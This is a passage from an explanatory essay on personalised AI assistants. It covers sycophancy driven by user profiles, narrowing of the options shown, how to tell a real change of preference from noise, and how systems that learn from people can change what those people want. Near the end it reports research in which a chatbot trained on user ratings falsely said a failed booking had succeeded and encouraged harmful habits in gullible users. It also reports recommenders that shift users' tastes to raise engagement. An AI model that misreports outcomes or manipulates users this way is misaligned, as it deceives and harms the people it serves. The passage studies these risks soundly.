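| The answer doesn't lean towards the user's preferences | 87 | 25 | 61.7 |

As in OP-Bench, the first baseline is almost automatic, but the fall is still informative because people are much better than models at leaving out irrelevant details. In one test in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, people ignored an irrelevant stored preference 86% of the time, while language models did so between 6% and 38% of the time. When asked for a present for a cat, a model drifted towards party gifts because the owner liked lively reunions.

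For the sycophancy score, an AI judge compared each answer with a general one and rated how far it had moved towards the user's preferences, with lower scores for larger moves. A large move can be harmless or even welcome, so a fall of 61.7 points doesn't mean that models wrongly agreed 61.7% more often. Results also vary widely with the measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had some of the lowest scores here, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who counted only unwarranted agreement, found rates close to zero for some Claude models.

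Preference narrowing is a separate problem, because an answer can leave out useful options without agreeing with anything the user believes. Suppose the novelist asks how to fix a slow middle section. Because her profile mentions literary fiction, the assistant suggests cutting pages and deepening a character, but never suggests adding a murder to the plot, which she might have loved.

To measure whether personalisation narrows what users see, Wang and colleagues gave models 100 requests for advice on behalf of 50 artificial users. They collected every option suggested for any user, about 20 per request, and had a language model mark which would be useful to each user. Then they checked how many of those useful options each answer contained. GPT-5.4 included 87.4% of them without user information and 35.1% with a profile and memory. The omitted options varied with the user's gender, age and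 physical health, in ways that followed social stereotypes.

The size of the narrowing is uncertain. A separate analysis of a sample of 800 results in the same paper attributes a fall of only about 5.5 points to the profile and 2.5 to memory. A short, well-chosen list can also be better than a long one. But someone who sees only the short list can't tell whether the system left out weaker options or options that people like her don't usually pick.

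### Tone, facts and contested values

In *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment*, Tolety, Mika and colleagues try to separate acceptable adaptation from flattery by type of question. When a question has a verifiable answer, only the style of the response should adapt to the user. Ambiguous questions are riskier because a model can stress whichever facts suit the user. Subjective questions are the riskiest because they have no correct answer to check against.

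Their rule works well for facts. If the novelist's heroine takes penicillin in 1912, the assistant should tell the novelist that nobody discovered it until 1928, however proud she is of her research. It can be blunt or kind, and explain the history at length or in one sentence.

The rule is hard to apply because tone can be hard to separate from content. "The middle might benefit from some tightening" is gentler than "The middle is dull, cut four pages," but it also leaves out how bad the problem is and what to do about it. A gentle answer follows the rule only if she would still learn from it that four pages should go.

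Models can sometimes adapt to a person without flattering them. Kelley and Riedl gave nine models a random description of the user, with traits such as age, education and personality, and had an AI judge compare the answers with ones written without the description. On personal advice, the personalised answer was more emotionally validating in 65.8% of comparisons but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 26.8%, so personal context made the models both warmer and more willing to challenge the user. On questions of blame, they became warmer without shifting the blame. On factual questions, personalisation didn't systematically increase sycophancy.

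The opposite happened in debates, where the personalised reply was the more open to the user's position in 70.4% of comparisons after the user agreed or disagreed with the model's argument. The researchers also ran ten-round debates with one model. Giving it a description of its opponent didn't make it abandon its position more often, but rebuttals that drew on the opponent's personal experience did. The descriptions were random, so they usually contained little about the user's beliefs on the topic. That may be why these results are milder than those for profiles matched to the question.

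On contested values, the assistant has to consider the job it has been given as well as the type of question. Suppose the novelist supports rent control. If she wants help with an opinion piece in favour of it, the assistant should argue her side. If she asks what economists have found, her politics shouldn't affect the answer. If she asks how she should vote, the answer should draw on her values and include the strongest reasons that someone who shares them might still vote no. Tolety and colleagues ask whether agreeing with a harmless opinion is sycophantic when no true answer exists, and they leave the question open.

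A more practical test is to reverse the profile and see what changes in the answer. If the novelist opposed rent control instead of supporting it, the opinion piece should switch sides, but the summary of the evidence should stay the same. If she preferred gentle notes to blunt ones, the wording should change, but the notes should still recommend cutting the four pages. Someone has to decide which parts of the answer her preferences may change, but the test can be run without knowing the correct answer.

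Tolety and colleagues go too far in arguing that maximising personalisation with current methods will almost inevitably produce sycophancy, since GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with real users' profiles and Claude 4.6 Opus hardly changed with artificial ones. Their answer to the objection that users will notice flattery and leave is better supported, because the participants who called an endorsing model objective hadn't noticed the flattery and wanted to come back.

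### What reduces it

The simplest remedy is to have the model decide, before it answers, whether it needs the profile and memories. Wang and colleagues tried this on five models. It worked well against irrelevant details, raising Claude Haiku 4.5's score for leaving them out from 15.6 to 91.0. It did less to reduce sycophancy or to broaden the options offered. GPT-5.4-mini's sycophancy score rose from 20.3 to 48.0, still far below the 99.5 it had without user information, and the share of useful options it included rose only from 39.1% to 45.4%. A model can easily drop a needless mention of someone's job, but the job may still have affected which options it generated.

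Changing the style of endorsing answers won't do much to weaken their effect. Cheng and colleagues varied whether the answers sounded warm or machine-like, and told some participants that a person had written them. Neither changed how strongly the endorsement affected people's judgement of themselves.

Developers can also change what they reward and test. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend balancing preference data so that agreement doesn't earn a reward when the user needs correcting. Tolety and colleagues propose penalising excessive agreement during training, but they haven't tested this. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when users like the model.

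An assistant could also check itself while it answers. Jain and colleagues suggest comparing the personalised answer with one written without any context and flagging excessive agreement. The assistant could go further and judge the novelist's chapter without her profile, then use the profile only to decide how to word the verdict. Knowing that she is proud of her slow middle, it could soften the criticism without removing it.

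That would be a mistake when the verdict should depend on the person. A vegetarian needs different dinner suggestions, and a writer who has already cut the middle of a draft twice may need different advice. Kelley and Riedl's advice results are consistent with this, since the models challenged people's framing more often when given information about them. Developers would therefore have to decide, for each kind of request, which personal facts may affect the verdict and which may affect only the wording. None of these studies tested a system that makes this distinction.

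## How can a system tell a change of mind from noise?

The novelist has picked blunt notes for months, but this week she picked gentle ones three times. She may have changed her mind, or she may be tired. If she is only tired and the system rewrites her profile, it replaces a correct record with a wrong one. But if she has changed her mind, the system will keep sending notes she no longer wants until it updates. How long it should wait depends partly on how often people contradict themselves when their preferences stay the same.

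### How steady are people?

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The researchers described each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and drinks per day before diagnosis. People could take part in up to five sessions of 60 pairs each. The same six pairs appeared twice in every session, in a shuffled layout so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

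On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and much less consistent when the features were more evenly split. People who weighed more features changed their answers more often, as did people who took longer to decide, though to a lesser extent.

The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that hard cases will look unstable even if nobody changes their mind. Someone who picks patient A with probability 0.95 goes against their usual answer 5% of the time. If the two patients score almost equally and the probability is 0.6, the same person does so 40% of the time.

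Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less, with a correlation of −0.12 between agreement and elapsed time. They then split people at the median on two measures, how steady their answers were and how steady their models were. 147 people were in the steadier half on both measures, and 153 were in the less steady half on both.

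Systems trained to predict people's choices made more errors on the 153 unsteady people than on the 147 steady ones. The gap was 16 percentage points for a neural network trained on one person's choices and 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because inconsistency limits how accurately any model can predict a person. But in three of the four tests, errors for the unsteady group also rose with the number of choices since training. Constant noise would make early and late choices equally hard to predict, so something about these people was probably changing.

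### What a record of choices can't show

Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow judgements that people have reconsidered and ignore changes caused by tiredness, wandering attention or other arbitrary factors. The two are hard to tell apart in their own data. People with steady answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, and their choices fit two explanations. They may have worked out which features mattered to them, in which case their last answers are the best guide, or they may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, in which case their first answers are better.

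A short record often can't show that a preference changed. Suppose the novelist picks blunt notes in four of her first five choices and two of her next five. This record is about 2.4 times as probable if her rate of choosing blunt notes fell from 80% to 40% as it is if the rate stayed at 60%. That ratio overstates the evidence for a change, because the 80% and 40% rates and the date of the change come from the record. If only one in ten such records contains a real change, the chance that this one does is about 21%.

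Asking the same question more than once would help a system tell a change of mind from noise. A person who gives two different answers within ten minutes has probably not revised her values, so the rate of such reversals is a rough measure of noise. If the novelist's answers disagree 15% of the time within a session and 40% of the time when they are months apart, noise alone is unlikely to explain the difference, though the comparison would not show why she changed.

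### Changes over weeks and months

Keswani and colleagues followed people for two weeks at most. For *HorizonBench* (2026), Li, Paranjape and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. At each survey, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, from food to attitudes to risk, on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences that it might affect. At the next survey, they rated those six again.

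The researchers had complete ratings for 470 planned events that had happened or were under way. They counted an event as changing someone's preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points, and 17.5% of events met this test. The ratings that moved that far did so by 3.64 points on average, a figure that excludes smaller changes by design. The 17.5% is hard to interpret as the effect of events because some ratings would have moved that far anyway, and the calculation doesn't subtract them. Participants also chose the preferences they thought the event might affect, so the rate for preferences in general could well be lower.

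Jiang and colleagues looked at behaviour instead of ratings when they built PersonaMem-v3. They extracted 1,554 histories, each following one artificial user's interest in one category of social media content. In 77% of them, the user kept coming back to the category. Interest faded in 13%, emerged in 8% and came in a short burst in 1%.

These shares don't measure how often real individuals change. The dataset pools the activity of about ten people with similar interests and resamples it to create each artificial user, which protects privacy but can obscure one person's change of mind. The histories cover only 30 days, and the analysis selected sustained ones, so it probably undercounts brief interests. Clicks also depend on what the platform showed. Still, both studies suggest that most preferences hold for weeks while a substantial minority shift, so a system needs to update a person's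 profile, but not after every unexpected choice.

### How fast should an estimate move?

A simple mathematical model describes the trade-off between steadiness and speed. Suppose the novelist's taste for bluntness is a number, and each of her reactions provides a reading of it with random noise of variance 1. Between readings, her true taste changes by a random amount with variance q. After each reading, the system moves its estimate a fraction a of the way towards the new reading.

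Each update keeps a share (1 − a) of the old error, plus the same share of whatever change has just happened, and lets in a share a of the new noise. If E is the average squared error in the long run, then E = (1 − a)²(E + q) + a², which gives

E = [(1 − a)²q + a²] / [a(2 − a)]

The table shows the error for a changeable user and a steady one.

| Updating speed, a | Changeable user, q = 0.01 | Steady user, q = 0.0001 |
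|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.010 |

At an updating speed of 0.5, the estimate jumps around with the noise. At 0.01, it averages out the noise but lags far behind the changeable user's preferences. The best speed is about 0.095 for the changeable user and 0.01 for the steady one, and using either user's best speed for the other makes the error about five times as large.

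A system may also need to update different preferences of the same person at different speeds. The novelist's vegetarianism may last for decades, while her taste in background music changes every month. The system could estimate a speed for each kind of preference from other users' records and adjust it as her own record grows.

The formula assumes many small changes, but a new job or a bereavement can change a preference overnight. After a sudden change, an estimate with a speed of 0.095 closes half the gap to the new preference in about seven readings, while one with a speed of 0.01 takes 69.

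### Giving old choices less weight

In *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024), Son, Bankes and colleagues apply the same idea to training on comparisons. They adapt direct preference optimisation, one of the methods that skip the separate reward model. The ordinary version treats a choice from two years ago like one from yesterday, so outdated choices look like random mistakes. The new version, non-stationary direct preference optimisation, lets the score r(x, y, t) depend on the time t. It then fits the present score by multiplying each comparison's contribution to the training loss by

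γ^(T − t − 1)

Here T is the present, t is when the person made the choice, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 steps. As γ approaches 1, the method approaches the ordinary one. In the novelist's example, a γ of 0.905 corresponds to an updating speed of 0.095, because both reduce the weight on old evidence by 9.5% at each step.

Son and colleagues simulated changing preferences by labelling comparisons with one reward model and then another, switching either suddenly or gradually. The discounted method clearly beat ordinary training when preferences changed and matched it when they didn't. But they trained a shared model on data gathered over time, and one person provides far fewer choices. With a γ of 0.95 and one choice per step, the weights of all her past choices never add up to more than 20, however long she uses the system.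 Discounting can therefore bring back the shortage of data that pooling was meant to solve.

It also weakens old evidence even when nothing has contradicted it. If the novelist last wrote about her father a year ago, her choices from then may now have almost no weight, although she has given no sign of wanting something different.

Methods that update after every message discount the past without an explicit formula, because later updates can overwrite earlier ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested one such method, which learns from users' replies. When a simulated user's preference flipped to its opposite after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional, the model quickly reversed what it had learned. In another experiment, the researchers introduced three compatible preferences one after another, 500 interactions apart, and the model learned each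 new one without losing the earlier ones. These simulated users changed at a set point and then replied consistently with the new preference, which is much easier to follow than a few ambiguous choices someone makes when tired.

### Noticing a change requires variety

An updating system can learn only from feedback on the answers it gives. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) examines this in a system that summarises product reviews for individual shoppers. The system keeps a weight for each of ten themes it finds in the reviews. It picks sentences on the themes with the highest weights, and a language model turns them into a summary, which the shopper rates. A rating above the shopper's recent average raises the weights of the themes in that summary, and a rating below it lowers them.

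Roy and colleagues tested the system on a simulated shopper whose interest moved gradually from one theme to another. The system's estimates lagged behind because each rating came only after the shopper had seen a summary. A version that always picked the highest-scoring sentences recovered poorly, while a version that added some randomness gradually shifted its weight to the new theme. The researchers suggest that the randomness helps to prevent an early form of lock-in, in which the system keeps selecting evidence that scored well under its first estimates.

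The assistant should therefore occasionally give the novelist a gentler set of notes, even when it is confident that she wants blunt ones. If her taste hasn't changed, these notes will be less useful to her than blunt ones would have been.

### Looking for the moment of change

A system can also give all its evidence full weight until it detects a change, then start again with new evidence. Statisticians call this change-point detection and have studied it since the 1940s, although *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data* (2022) found little earlier theory for pairwise comparisons.

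Suppose the novelist picks blunt notes 80% of the time, and the system checks her choices in batches of ten. Under a strict rule, the system discards her record and starts again if three or fewer of the ten are blunt. If her true rate drops to 20%, this rule detects the change in the first full batch 88% of the time, and it almost never raises a false alarm. But if her rate drops only to 60%, it detects the change 5% of the time. A looser rule, under which the system starts again if six or fewer are blunt, detects the smaller change 62% of the time. It also raises a false alarm in 12% of batches, so a user whose preferences never change has a 72% chance of losing her record at least once in 100 choices.

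*Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2022) adds change detection to a learner that repeatedly shows two options and records which one wins. Its DETECT algorithm first runs an ordinary learner for a set period to find the favourite. It then compares the favourite with each alternative, keeps a window of results for every pair, and resets the learner when the results shift. According to the paper, smaller changes are harder for a related algorithm to detect, as in the novelist's example.

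If a person has many preferences, a full reset also discards what the system learned about the ones that haven't changed. The novelist may have turned against bluntness, but she probably still wants short answers about code. The system would do better to relearn only the preference that seems to have changed, starting from the average user's preference instead of from nothing.

### Passing interests and lasting ones

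Some changes are real but temporary. A writer who asks about cruises for three weeks may never mention them again after booking one. Ziems and colleagues list this as an open problem and ask how a system can tell someone exploring a new hobby from an expert with a consistent way of working.

A system can keep separate profiles for long-term preferences and short-term interests, and require more evidence for the long-term ones. Jiang and colleagues built the profiles of their artificial users this way. An explicit action that supports a preference, such as a like, counts for one point, and an implicit one, such as watching a video almost to the end, counts for half a point. A long-term preference needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit. A short-term interest needs only three, because it has less time to gather support. The researchers set these thresholds by trial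 and error for one dataset, so other systems would need their own.

*UPSHIFT* (2026) looks for a user's lasting preferences by averaging over sessions. It represents the user's corrections as shifts in the language model's internal activity and averages them into a single direction. For each new request, the system adds a multiple of that direction to the model's activity without changing its weights. Averaging should mostly cancel out the subject of any one session and keep requests the user makes repeatedly. But a plain average also combines sessions from before and after a change of mind. If the novelist asked for bluntness in ten sessions and then gentleness in ten, the two could cancel out as well.

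A system also needs to stop using short-term interests once they end. Jiang and colleagues tested whether assistants still relied on expired interests, such as planning a cruise or shipping a car. GPT-5.5 with a written memory used the outdated interest 25.7% of the time. With Mem0, which stores short dated facts and retrieves those most similar to the request, the rate was 51.4%. For assistants that searched the user's history with their own tools, it was 37–40%. A search by similarity keeps finding a fact about cruises long after the cruise is over, because that fact is still the best match for a question about holidays.

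Systems can also forget preferences that still hold. In the same study, a language model updated a written memory by adding, editing, merging and removing lines. Each update dropped or reworded about 14% of the lines. When the memory could hold 2,048 tokens, 63% of the facts the model had added survived to the end in some form, compared with 91% when it could hold 8,192. But the larger memory barely improved the assistant's answers, which were still worst when the earliest evidence for a preference lay towards the middle of the user's history.

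### The event behind the change

People often mention what has happened to them long before they say what they now want. *HorizonBench* describes a user who likes Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive, and from then on prefers direct advice. She never states the new preference, so when she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, an assistant that searches her history finds only the old one.

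To test whether models can follow such changes, Li and colleagues simulated 360 users with six months of conversations each, about 4,300 messages per user. A life event has a 15% chance of changing two to five related preferences, a rate based on the human surveys. Each of the 4,245 questions offers five replies, and the model has to pick the one that suits the user now. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference.

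The best of 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right. Ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing, which is possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models, some of them among the 25, had answered wrongly without the history. On average, 29.2% of wrong answers matched the old preference, and every model exceeded the 25% expected if wrong answers were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. Every model was less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 points on average.

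Those gaps are small, and accuracy was low even on preferences that had never changed, so outdated preferences explain only part of the difficulty. They mattered more in a set of shorter histories, where the user had last expressed the preference within the previous two weeks. In that set, 47.7% of wrong answers matched the old preference.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, did no better on 200 questions when the researchers gave them only the relevant conversations, so long histories weren't the main obstacle. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11. The models could use a new preference once the user had stated it, but often failed to infer it from the event. People found this inference easier, with a majority of three annotators choosing the intended new preference for 87% of the 60 questions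 they checked after seeing the old preference and the conversation about the event.

When a keyword search picked ten messages to replace the full history, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2%. The search found the conversation about the event in 18.5% of cases, less than the 22.1% expected from a random selection of the same size. Keyword search relies on shared words, and a message about a promotion has few in common with a question about being liked.

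A system could instead record what each memory depends on, and review the dependent memories when something changes. *PACMI* (2026) proposes such links. If one memory supports a second, and the second led to a decision, then evidence against the first casts doubt on both the second memory and the decision. For example, the novelist's move from London to Leeds would invalidate the note that she lives in London, and with it her preferred writing café and the plan to meet her editor there on Fridays. The system should keep the old memories as history, since she may still ask where she used to write.

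Current assistants often miss such consequences. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) created 400 scenarios for *STALE*, a test of whether an assistant detects that a memory is out of date, rejects a question that assumes the old facts, and applies the new ones without a reminder. Models often accepted an outdated assumption if the user's question contained it. They also had trouble identifying when a change in one part of a person's life should cancel related memories. The researchers built a prototype that searches for affected memories when new information arrives, before any question depends on them.

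Linking a life event to other facts about a person is safer than inferring a change in their tastes. A move to Leeds ends a routine in London, but a promotion may not change someone's love of Socratic discussion. In the human surveys, more than four in five events failed the test for changing preferences, even though participants had picked the preferences most likely to be affected. A system that rewrote the profile after every life event would usually be wrong, so it should instead check whether the person's preferences have changed.

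### Asking the person

In *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues separate what a message suggests from what the system saves. Their method, CORE, saves clear evidence of a lasting preference to the user's profile, defers evidence that is relevant but unclear, and ignores the rest. It can also ask the user a question before answering.

If CORE commits the evidence, it changes the probability b(v) that the user holds preference v as follows:

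new b(v) ∝ old b(v) · exp(g · Δ(v))

Here Δ(v) measures how strongly the message supports v, and g lies between 0 and 1. A message that is ambiguous or conflicts with the existing profile gets a smaller g. Suppose the odds are 9 to 1 that the novelist prefers blunt notes, and five messages in a bad week each support gentle notes with a strength of 0.5. A system that always uses a g of 1 ends with odds of about 0.7 to 1, so it rates gentle notes as her more likely preference. With a g of 0.2, the odds are still 5.5 to 1. If CORE defers all five messages, the odds stay at 9 to 1.

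The researchers tested CORE on conversations that first established a preference and then challenged it with passing remarks, contradictions and appeals to authority or emotion. CORE wrongly saved conflicting evidence in 11.6% of the relevant turns, 9.3 percentage points lower than an earlier method called RLPA. When the challenges came before the system had learned anything about the user, the error rate was 20.9%, compared with 31.6% for RLPA. CORE could save a lasting change at once if the user stated it clearly, but it held back tentative changes until the user confirmed them.

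Part of the benefit came from asking. Without the ability to ask, the system failed to clarify unclear evidence in 42.7% of cases, up from 18.4%. However, Zhang, Li and colleagues used a small language model and controlled conversations, and they acknowledge that CORE may be slow to follow a real change if the user expresses it weakly. CORE also keeps no lasting store of deferred evidence. It can combine five faint hints from one conversation because it reads them together, but if they are spread over five months, each may look too weak to save.

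The novelist's three gentle choices are reason enough for the system to ask whether she wants gentler notes from now on or only this week. Answering would take her a few seconds and would distinguish between two explanations that both fit her choices. Keswani and colleagues likewise recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices, and suggest showing people where their answers conflict. If she says she is exhausted, the assistant can be gentle until Monday and leave her profile unchanged. Her reply won't show whether the assistant helped to change her taste, or settle whether her new preference is the one to follow.

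Too many questions would make the assistant tiresome, so it should ask only when the reply would change what it does. If both explanations lead to the same notes on this chapter, it can wait for more evidence. If she is about to have it revise the whole book in a gentler style, it should ask first.

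## Can a system that keeps learning from a person change what that person wants?

Suppose the novelist's record shows her choosing gentle notes more and more often over six months. This may be estimate drift, because she could react only to the notes the assistant showed her. Or it may be induced change, because months of gentle notes altered her taste. Showing her more varied notes would help expose drift, but it may not expose induced change, because in that case the record would be right about what she wants now.

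### Data that confirm themselves

Suppose a user likes 50% of articles on topic A and 60% of articles on topic B. A system shows one article on each topic, then always shows the topic with the higher share of likes. There is a 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% chance that the user likes the first article on A and dislikes the first article on B. A's share is then 100% and B's is 0%. Later dislikes will lower A's share but can never bring it to zero, so the system never shows B again.

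In another 20% of cases, the user dislikes both articles. If the system picks topics at random until the user likes something, the first article they like is on A about 45% of the time, and the system again stops showing B. The system therefore gets stuck on the worse topic in at least 29% of cases, although the user never changed and every recorded reaction was genuine. The system's picture of the user has locked in, and its estimate for A will become very accurate. Testing on held-out choices won't reveal the mistake if those choices are also about A.

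Choosing some topics at random helps. If the system does this one turn in ten, it shows B about once every 20 turns. B's record typically catches up with A's after five or six more articles, which takes 100 to 120 turns. That is a long wait for someone who uses the system twice a week, so a system should choose at random more often at the start. Roy and colleagues' review summariser does this by gradually reducing its randomness.

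A written memory can also produce evidence that seems to confirm it. Yao (2026) argues in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, a conceptual paper without data, that an assistant's earlier guesses about a user stay in the conversation and shape its later guesses, so the user's current message matters less and less. If the novelist's profile says "prefers encouragement", the assistant will encourage her, and her polite thanks will look like further evidence for the entry.

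People may also change what they ask for while their tastes stay the same. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which 100 users ask each of two models for a routine email. Both models write a usable draft 90% of the time, but the newer model's drafts are more often excellent. Users who get an excellent draft ask for a harder email next, while those who get a merely usable one make another routine request. The newer model succeeds with 70% of hard emails and the older one with 30%. Yet the newer model's success rate over the two rounds is lower, at 81% compared with 87%, because it receives far more hard requests.

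A company that compared these success rates would keep the worse model. Li points out that a model can also improve its score by steering users towards easy requests, without getting better at any of them. If the assistant gives the novelist poor advice about plots, she may ask only about spelling. Her ratings would rise, and the log would look as if she had lost interest in plots.

### A decision process in which the person can change

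Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe induced change mathematically. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step. At each step, the system takes an action a in a state s. The action earns a score and determines the probability of each possible next state. The scoring function never changes.

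Their dynamic-reward version adds θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how the person judges an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own scoring function R_θ. The system's actions can change θ as well as the state of the world, so the process needs a probability for both:

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

This is the probability of the next state and the next θ, given the current state and θ and the system's action. For the novelist, s could be her draft, a the notes she receives, and θ her attitude to criticism. A page of harsh notes may change both her draft and her attitude to criticism.

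Once θ can change, the same notes can get one score from the novelist as she was in January and another from the novelist as she is in August. A training objective has to use somebody's view, even if its designers never thought about whose. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time use the view that the user has at the moment of each click. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward:

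Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

If people judge each moment by what they want at the time, which seems reasonable, a system can raise its score by changing what they want. In a hypothetical example, Bob doesn't believe in conspiracy theories and doesn't want to see them. At each step, a recommender can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. The first time it shows him the content, it scores −100, because Bob still judges it by his original view. The content then makes him a believer, and each further step of it scores +100. If the recommender stops, he returns to his original view.

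Suppose that doing nothing scores 0. The table gives the total for a system that shows Bob conspiracy content at every step.

| Number of steps | Total by Bob's view at each step | Total by Bob's original view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 | 800 | −1,000 |

Over n steps, the real-time total is 100 × (n − 2), so converting Bob scores best whenever there are three or more steps, even though the result gets worse with every step when judged by his original view.

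This objective has an influence incentive, meaning that the best-scoring behaviour changes the person's preferences. By Carroll and colleagues' definition, such an incentive exists if every best-scoring policy makes the person's views develop differently from how they would have with a system that does nothing. The system can learn to convert Bob without being designed to do so or having an explicit model of his beliefs, because training reinforces whatever behaviour leads to higher totals.

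We can't tell from the numbers whether the influence is harmful. The scores could be the same if the conspiracy content were replaced with opera, which Bob hates at first and then loves. Carroll and colleagues note that this kind of change can make the influence seem desirable, and many people would now say that the system had taught Bob something. They compare eight objectives that use different views of the person, and find weaknesses in all of them.

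### Why a different planning horizon doesn't remove the incentive

The planning horizon is the number of future steps that count towards the score. With a horizon of one or two steps, a system gains nothing from converting Bob. But Carroll and colleagues show that a short horizon is not a reliable remedy, because changing the horizon in either direction can remove some incentives to influence people and create others.

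A longer horizon makes slow influence possible, such as gradually shifting someone's politics, and gives it more time to raise the score. Carroll and colleagues consider a person with two possible views, where one action permanently switches the person from the first view to the second. They prove that if the long-run average score after the switch exceeds the best average available without it by some fixed margin, then with a long enough horizon the best-scoring behaviour always includes the switch.

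The reason is that the switch lowers approval once and raises it at every later step. Suppose that putting the novelist off blunt notes loses the system 20 points of approval, and then gains it half a point more for every chapter because gentle notes are easier to get right. The system recovers the loss after 40 chapters, so the switch is worth making over a horizon of a hundred chapters but not over a horizon of ten.

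A short horizon has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out delayed harm. A misleading headline gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later. A recommender that optimizes only for the reader's next response picks this headline every time, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

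A short horizon also fails to protect Bob once he believes in conspiracy theories, because showing him more conspiracy content then scores 100 points immediately. It fails even earlier if he rates the content after it has converted him, because the rating then reflects his new view and the system is rewarded for converting him within a single step. People usually rate a chatbot's answer after reading it, so an answer that changes their view can get a higher rating because of that change.

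Even if a per-user model scores only the next answer, its developer may make decisions based on results over a longer period. Suppose a company tests two versions of an assistant that uses such a model for three months and keeps the one with the higher ratings. The company may select the version that made its users easier to please.

### Simulated users of a recommender

The theory shows that some objectives reward a system for influencing what people want, but not whether a trained system would learn to do so. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using simulated users whose tastes moved towards what they expected the recommender to offer. In the simulation, users with certain tastes were also more predictable than others, and therefore easier to engage.

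A recommender trained for long-term engagement moved users' tastes away from where they started and concentrated them in one region. A recommender that looked one step ahead did the same to a lesser degree. When users saw random recommendations, their tastes remained more varied and drifted in a different direction.

The researchers then rewarded the long-term recommender for choices that users would also have valued with their initial tastes, and with the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. This in effect penalizes other shifts in taste. The table shows average totals over ten steps, where higher is better.

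| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender was the most engaging, but the choices it led people to make had a slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. The penalty raised that value to 6.21 and cut engagement by about 30%. Some improvement in the last two columns is unsurprising, since the penalised system was trained on exactly those measures. The drop in engagement is more informative, because a company that earns money from engagement would have to accept it to use the penalty.

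A company also can't see its users' true tastes, so Carroll and colleagues trained a second model to predict how tastes would shift, using only records of what the simulated users had seen and chosen. Judged by the users' initial tastes, a long-term recommender trained with these predictions and the penalty achieved a true value of 5.61, compared with −1.24 without the penalty. However, the predictions understated the harm done by the ordinary long-term recommender, estimating its value at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. A developer who relied on them would still have ranked the systems correctly.

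These results show that a recommender can learn to influence people's preferences during training, and that a penalty can discourage this. They don't show how often it happens on real platforms, because the researchers designed their simulation so that changing people's tastes would benefit the recommender. The researchers cite earlier experiments in which changing what people saw affected their behaviour, mood, beliefs or preferences, which supports the weaker claim that recommenders can influence people. But they wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice.

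The penalty would be harder to apply to an assistant. Random recommendations roughly approximate having no recommender, but random answers would be a poor guide to how the novelist's taste would have developed without an assistant.

### Training a language model on users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the question in chatbots rather than recommenders. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model began to behave harmfully within a few rounds, although it had already received safety training.

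In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. In another setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. The researchers concede that the second setting was unrealistic.

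They also tested what happens when only a few users reward bad behaviour. In therapy-like conversations, 2% of users gave good ratings when the model encouraged harmful habits, and the rest gave good ratings for sound advice. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in the 2% and to give everyone else sound advice. It identified the susceptible users from background information that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed these explicit descriptions.

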